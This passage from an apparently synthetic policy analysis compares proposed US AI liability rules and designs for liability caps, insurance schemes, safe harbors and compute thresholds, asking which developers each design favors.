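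The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk.

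None of the provisions that Hashim and Stanciuc describe would reduce the damages a developer owes. A state court that could not stop a model before a catastrophe could still make its developer pay afterward. Preventing the court from acting earlier still protects the developer, but it doesn't help people avoid injury.

According to capture theory, an incumbent will ask for rules that are expensive for its rivals. Anthropic's draft partly does the opposite. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the easiest, cheapest audit, which would hold down costs for a startup as well as for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the company was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The draft looks like lighter regulation for incumbents and imitators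 alike, and it is hard to see how that alone would keep an entrant out.

The draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### The Senate draft and the CLAIM Act

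Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. According to Stan, it would make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block some unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in court. The bill would apply only to the most advanced models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make these models, according to the Reuters report Stan relied on.

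The bill's effect on liability depends on who could enforce the duty of care. If victims could sue over a breach, they would gain a federal claim. If only the government could sue and the bill overrode state negligence law, victims could end up with less legal recourse than they have now. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so both outcomes remain possible.

Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she released as a discussion draft on October 7, would increase liability by making it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, Wu reports. Trahan is also a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which suggests she does not see federal safety rules as a replacement for lawsuits. Easier suits would expose Anthropic's $131 billion in cash to more claims, but they could also raise legal bills for small developers unless the final text exempts those developers.

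| Proposal | Victims' lawsuits | State law | Small developers | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No shield for developers | Overrides frontier safety rules in three areas | Lighter duties | Before House committees |
| Anthropic's draft | No reported change to damages | Similar, and bars state orders suspending a model | Probably cheap evaluations | Anthropic revising it, October |
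| Senate draft | Depends on who enforces the duty of care | Overrides state AI laws | Outside its scope unless their models are among the most advanced | In negotiation, September |
| CLAIM Act | Easier to bring | Not clear | Possibly higher legal costs | Discussion draft, October |

Other lawmakers also wanted developers to bear more liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). On the day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a wider framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Congress had not given the laboratories a federal liability shield by early December, whether or not they were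 lobbying for one.

### Smaller developers and the White House Accord

Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than Anthropic, objected to the antitrust waiver, even though a smaller company would normally gain if the leaders slowed down. Its objection fits the fear that the leaders would use their talks to set standards that everyone else had to follow. It does not show that Cohere would refuse a liability cap.

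Small developers want protection from liability too, as the open-source objections to California's SB 1047 showed. They could reasonably oppose a safe harbor like SB 3444's but support one they could qualify for, so the question of whether rivals object needs a separate answer for each design.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how large companies can influence standards without a new law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to its voluntary commitments in September. On December 3, the White House said the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

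None of the six is a startup, and any of them can easily afford an auditor. The accord imposes no requirements on entrants, but like the Illinois audit law, it could make audits common industry practice. An entrant without an audit would then be at a disadvantage in court. A later safe harbor might also copy the accord's standards, which the six would already meet. Meta gives open-weight developers a large representative in the group, though it has far more money than most of them.

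### How much motives reveal

Lobbying shows what a company expects to gain, but the company can be wrong, and it can gain without its rivals losing. The big reactor makers lobbied for the Price-Anderson Act, which also covered their small suppliers, so a list of the law's lobbyists would have left out some of the companies it helped.

A company can also support a good rule for selfish reasons. A developer that already pays for thorough testing would like its competitors to pay too, and the public may be safer if they do. The developer's motive is a reason to look harder at details such as who sets the standard and what the tests cost, but it doesn't show whether the rule is a mistake.

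The critics have interests as well. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capital firms want the startups they invest in to face fewer rules. Bessent belongs to an administration that has resisted new safety regulation, and the argument that liability is enough gives it a reason to keep resisting. The R Street Institute's warning about capture supports the private governance it already favored. These interests don't make the critics' arguments wrong, just as Amodei's position at Anthropic doesn't make his wrong.

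The laboratories' disagreements also count against treating them as one lobby. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444, then both endorsed the audit law that Illinois passed. They differed again over whether a waiver was needed. Rival incumbents can still share an interest in keeping entrants out, so the disagreements don't disprove capture. But a bill's text shows who qualifies and who pays, which is better evidence than anything its supporters or opponents say about each other's motives.

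## Designs that change who gains

A liability cap can favor the largest developers, the smallest ones or neither, depending on how lawmakers write it. A flat cap in the billions helps only rich firms, while a cap that is lower for smaller developers may help only them. Lawmakers can also tie insurance to risk, lighten a safe harbor's duties for small firms, or write protections that cover legal bills instead of damages, though companies can game nearly all the designs described here.

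### A cap proportional to size

Suppose a statute limits each developer's liability to half its assets. The three imaginary developers, with assets of $1,000 billion, $100 billion and $1 billion, would have caps of $500 billion, $50 billion and $0.5 billion. The two larger firms would save nothing, because the worst disaster in that example costs $50 billion. The smallest firm's expected payments would fall from $11 million a year to $5.5 million. It would also survive either disaster, which could matter more to its founders than the savings.

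The percentage makes a big difference. With a cap of 10% of assets, the $100 billion firm would save $40 million a year, while the trillion-dollar firm would still save nothing. A specialist laboratory could then gain a small advantage over a company like Google.

The smallest firm's saving comes out of victims' compensation. If that firm caused $2 billion of harm, victims could collect $0.5 billion under the half-of-assets cap instead of $1 billion, while victims of the same accident at a larger firm would collect the full $2 billion. The small firm would also have less reason to be careful.

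Lawmakers would have to define assets too. A cap set at half of Anthropic's assets would be about $875 billion if assets meant its market value after its first day of trading, and about $65 billion if they meant its reported cash. If the law subtracted purchase commitments from that cash, the cap would be zero. Companies would quickly learn which definition suited them and arrange their accounts to fit it.

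A rich company could also move its riskiest model into a small subsidiary. If the $100 billion firm gave a subsidiary $1 billion in assets, its expected payments would drop from $70 million to $5.5 million a year. Courts that might otherwise make the parent pay could hesitate if a statute had set the subsidiary's liability limit.

### Counting affiliates together

The usual remedy is to add up the assets of all companies under common control. California's 2025 frontier law does this with revenue to define large developers. Applying the same rule to the cap would return the subsidiary's limit to $50 billion.

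Much then depends on the definition of control. If it means owning more than half of the shares, a parent company can keep 49% and find friendly investors for the rest. If 20% is enough, a startup that sells that much to a large technology company loses its low cap, so small developers would have a reason to turn down some of the industry's richest investors.

An ownership test would also have missed Allied Chemical's handover of Kepone production, because two former employees owned the small company that took over. A law could extend the test to companies that depend on each other through contracts, but that might catch an independent startup that rents all its computing from one cloud provider.

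### How the United States insures rocket launches

American space law ties insurance to the danger of each launch instead of the size of the company. Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield (2025), in *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, describe three layers of responsibility for injuries and damage to outsiders:

- The launch company insures itself, or shows that it has the money, for the "maximum probable loss." The FAA calculates this figure, which cannot exceed $500 million for outsiders' claims.
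- The federal government may pay further claims, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars.
- The company owes anything above that.

The company must also cover up to $100 million of damage to government property. Both limits fall if the world insurance market can't supply that much coverage at a reasonable cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

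GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) put the federal layer at about $2.7 billion that year, which would be roughly $4 billion today after inflation. Congress still has to provide the money, and the government won't pay for a launch company's willful misconduct. The company is liable again above the federal layer, so this is subsidized insurance rather than a true cap. Britain passed a law in late 2025 that does cap spaceflight operators' liability, according to Gallagher's *Regulatory developments in the space race* (2026).

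The required insurance is often around $100 million, according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an industry committee that the FAA convened. To set the amount, the FAA simulates possible accidents and looks for the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. It values each casualty at $3 million, so 30 casualties would require $90 million of cover before counting property damage.

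Suppose an AI law copied this scheme, with $500 million of insurance and a $4 billion federal layer for each disaster. If insurers charged no margin and Congress paid its part, the three developers' expected yearly costs would change as follows.

| Firm's assets | Today | Under the launch scheme | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn | $70m | $51m | $19m |
| $100bn | $70m | $51m | $19m |
| $1bn | $11m | $6.5m | $4.5m |

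The smallest firm saves the most relative to its assets, and its yearly chance of failing falls from 1.1% to 0.1%. Its victims' expected compensation rises from $11 million to $25.5 million a year. Taxpayers help fund this compensation, at an expected cost of $19 million a year for each developer. If insurers charged double the fair premium, the smallest firm would pay more than it does today but would still be much less likely to fail.

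### Whether newer launch companies benefited

Congress created the scheme in 1988. Through the 1990s, established contractors such as Lockheed Martin and McDonnell Douglas dominated an industry that usually made five to ten commercial launches a year. By September 2024 SpaceX, founded in 2002, had made 375 of the 730 launches since 1989, according to Tolliver and colleagues.

The scheme didn't stop a newcomer, SpaceX, from overtaking the incumbents, but it probably wasn't the main reason SpaceX succeeded. Launches grew fastest from 2017, almost thirty years after the scheme began, as SpaceX reused its rockets. Governments were also major customers, providing 53% of the launch industry's worldwide revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

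The FAA's committee credits the scheme with helping bring in many new operators. Its members came from the aerospace and aviation industries and wanted lower insurance requirements, so they had an interest in praising the scheme. No member of the public had been hurt in roughly 1,000 American launches since 1986, which suggests the federal layer helped newcomers more by reassuring investors than by paying claims.

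Insurance also costs small launch companies more relative to the price of a launch. A $150,000 policy would add 2% to the price of a $7.5 million launch but only 0.2% to a $75 million one. The committee reports that insurance brokers have seen the FAA impose large insurance requirements on small rockets. The market has meanwhile become concentrated again, and SpaceX makes about five of every six American launches.

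### Could anyone estimate AI losses this way?

The FAA can model a rocket's path, the ways it might fail and where the debris would land. An AI disaster is harder to model because it has no such path and somebody may cause it on purpose. Small errors in the estimated odds could also greatly change the required insurance. In the three-firm example, if the law counted any loss with at least a 0.05% yearly chance, the maximum probable loss would be $50 billion. If experts then cut their estimate of the worse disaster's yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.04%, it would drop to $2 billion.

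Even with rockets, choosing the cutoff is partly political. In 1996 the FAA explained that a one-in-a-million cutoff would have put the loss at zero, so no insurance would have been required. It chose one in ten million because it thought Congress wanted companies to carry a meaningful amount. The committee now wants the FAA to adopt one in a million. Without a vote in Congress, that change would lower the companies' insurance and let the federal layer start at a smaller loss.

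The FAA revised the method to address known weaknesses, GAO (2017) reported. The committee also wants companies to be able to run the calculation themselves before they apply for a license. That could lead them to choose safer launch sites, but an AI developer with the same access might learn to lower its score without lowering the risk.

An estimate of potential losses would be more believable for an AI product with firm limits. If 1,000 customers each let an agent spend up to $10,000, the agents can waste at most $10 million of the customers' money. A startup selling such an agent could need far less insurance than a frontier developer. But an entrant whose model was as dangerous as an incumbent's would need just as much.

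Timing is also a problem, as it is with SAFETY Act approval. The U.S. Code gives the government 90 days to calculate a launch company's maximum probable loss, which is a long time in the commercial life of a frontier model.

For open-weight models, the harder problem is deciding when the insurance should end. Launch insurance covers a short period, and after it expires, the federal layer applies from the first dollar of loss under the eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*. The same rule could protect a small open-weight developer whose model causes harm years after release, but it would also leave taxpayers with most of the cost and give the developer little reason to consider harm in those later years.

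### Duties that grow with the firm

Texas has a safe harbor whose requirements depend on the size of the business. Under SB 2610, which took effect in September 2025, victims of a data breach cannot collect punitive damages from a small business that maintained an adequate cybersecurity program. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) sets these requirements.

| Employees | Requirements |
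|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simplified measures, including password policies and staff training |
| 20 to 99 | Moderate measures, including a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security |
| 100 to 249 | A full industry framework, such as the federal government's NIST framework |
| 250 or more | Not eligible |

A similar scale could make an AI safe harbor affordable for entrants. If the full duties cost $20 million a year and a lighter version cost $1 million, an entrant with $100 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on them instead of 20%.

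The protection in Texas isn't worth much, though. Victims can still collect ordinary damages, and Texas generally allows punitive damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, which a business with a good security program is unlikely to have committed. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that the law does little to change businesses' risks. It also criticizes the law for covering businesses "in this state" without defining the phrase.

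The law has no rule that counts affiliates together, so a large company could try to keep its customer data in a subsidiary with 200 employees. Headcount is also a poor guide to danger in AI, since 15 people could fine-tune a powerful open model into something very harmful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses thresholds based on the model as well as the developer. Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring anyone with a sufficiently capable model to run the same dangerous-capability tests, but asking small firms for less paperwork and fewer audits.

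### Sudden and gradual thresholds

In Texas, a business with 249 employees can lose its protection by hiring one more person. Compute thresholds create the same problem with much higher stakes. The European Union presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and a since-revoked US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. At the chip prices assumed earlier, training runs of those sizes cost about $14 million and $139 million.

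If crossing a threshold of 10^26 operations brings immunity, as in Illinois SB 3444, a developer that planned to use 99% of that amount can qualify by spending another $1.4 million on computing, even if the extra training doesn't improve the model. If crossing it instead brings duties that cost $20 million a year, the same developer will stop at 99% and improve the model in some other way.

A gradual rule weakens both incentives. Duties could begin at half the threshold and rise steadily to the full $20 million a year at one and a half times the threshold. The last 1% of computing would then add $0.2 million a year in duties instead of $20 million. Protection could rise along the same scale.

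Gradual rules also have drawbacks. A developer at 60% of the threshold, exempt under a sudden cutoff, would pay $2 million a year. Regulators would need exact computing figures from every firm in the range, and an audit can't be scaled by percentage as a payment can. They could vary how often audits take place or how many tests a developer runs, but a few well-spaced steps might be easier to enforce. India's nuclear caps rise in such steps, while the American reactor charge jumps from nothing to its full amount at 100 megawatts.

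### Sharing the cost of compliance

Small developers could also share the fixed costs of qualifying. Suppose that $15 million of the $20 million pays for designing tests and keeping specialists on staff, and $5 million pays for testing one developer's models. Ten entrants that split the $15 million equally would pay $6.5 million each. An incumbent would save less relative to its revenue, and it might not want to share its own tests with rivals. However, one bad shared test could leave all ten entrants without protection.

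Trout proposes requiring major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that they own together. The insurer could also research safety and inspect its members. He would bar "pure captives," which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, so that rich developers couldn't satisfy the rule by insuring themselves. But if new developers also had to join, an insurer owned by incumbents could overcharge or reject them.

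Free public testing would help entrants more if the testing agency had enough staff. Launch companies already depend on the FAA for the loss estimate and the license. The FAA's commercial space office had 158 employees in August 2024, and industry witnesses have told Congress that it needs more money to keep up. Former officials suggested charging fees, but many companies objected that fees would be especially hard on new entrants.

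A queue for AI tests would hurt a startup with one model more than a company that can sell its existing models while it waits. Large developers could also fill the queue with minor updates. The testing agency could reserve places for small firms or charge large ones for each test.

### Paying only for the defense

A law could help developers pay their lawyers without limiting damages. A public fund could lend an entrant the $20 million that a four-year defense cost in the earlier example and require repayment only if the entrant lost. Victims could still recover everything the developer was able to pay, and the developer would still have a reason to prevent harm.

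Under the launch law, the government covers reasonable litigation expenses only as part of a victim's successful claim, so a company that wins still has to pay its own lawyers. The EU lets large customers waive reimbursement from small software suppliers, but the waiver doesn't cover a supplier's legal fees when a victim sues it directly.

A developer might drag out a case it ought to settle if somebody else is paying its legal costs. A fixed limit on those payments for each case would discourage this, and so would paying the victims' lawyers when the victims win. Covering legal costs would suit volunteers and small open-weight developers well, since they may face long arguments about who altered a model, but it would not protect them from a large judgment.

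### Expiry dates

An expiry date lets lawmakers reconsider a liability shield once the industry has matured, but a short-lived shield favors firms that already have products. If protection lasted from 2027 to 2032, an incumbent would get five years of it, while a startup founded in 2029 that needed two years to build its first model would get one year.

Renewals also favor companies that can afford lobbyists. PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, a copy of the launch statute, lists nine extensions of the federal layer since 1999, some for only a year. The current extension ends on September 30, 2028. Tolliver and colleagues report that critics say the repeated deadlines make planning harder for American launch companies than for foreign rivals with more stable government cover.

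An extension can be much shorter than that. A 2015 law protecting companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire on September 30, 2026. That month the House passed a stopgap funding bill extending it to December 11, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). A ten-week extension is too short to persuade investors to fund a multiyear AI project.

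Lawmakers could instead protect each developer for five years after its first release. This would favor entrants only if an affiliate rule stopped incumbents from creating a new company every five years. For open-weight developers, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the five-year limit applied to the release or to the harm. If it applied to the harm, a developer could lose its protection while old copies of its model were still in use. If it applied to the release, developers would have a reason to publish risky models just before the deadline.

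### Who gains from each design

The table covers each design on its own, assuming that affiliate rules work. A low cap combined with compulsory insurance, for instance, could affect a small developer quite differently from either rule alone.

| Design | Large incumbents | Specialist laboratories | Small entrants | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at a share of assets | Little or nothing | Could gain if the share is low | Lower payments and a better chance of survival | Small ones gain; Meta gains little |
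| Launch-style insurance with a federal layer | Modest saving | Modest saving | Much lower risk of ruin, if they can afford the insurance | Depends on who pays after the insurance ends |
| Duties that grow with size | Full cost, which they can afford | Full cost, which the largest can afford | Cheaper protection | Small ones gain, unless they must monitor users |
| Shield only above a compute threshold | Protected | Protected if their training runs are large enough | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded, except the largest |
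| Gradual threshold for duties and protection | Little change | Little change | Partial protection at partial cost | Same as closed developers of their size |
| Shared or public testing | Small saving | Small saving | Large saving, if the queue is short | Helps before release only |
| Defense costs only | Negligible | Negligible | Can afford to fight weak claims | Most useful to volunteers and nonprofits |
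| Early expiry date | Full benefit for existing products | Full benefit for existing products | Little benefit while still building | May lose protection while copies remain in use |
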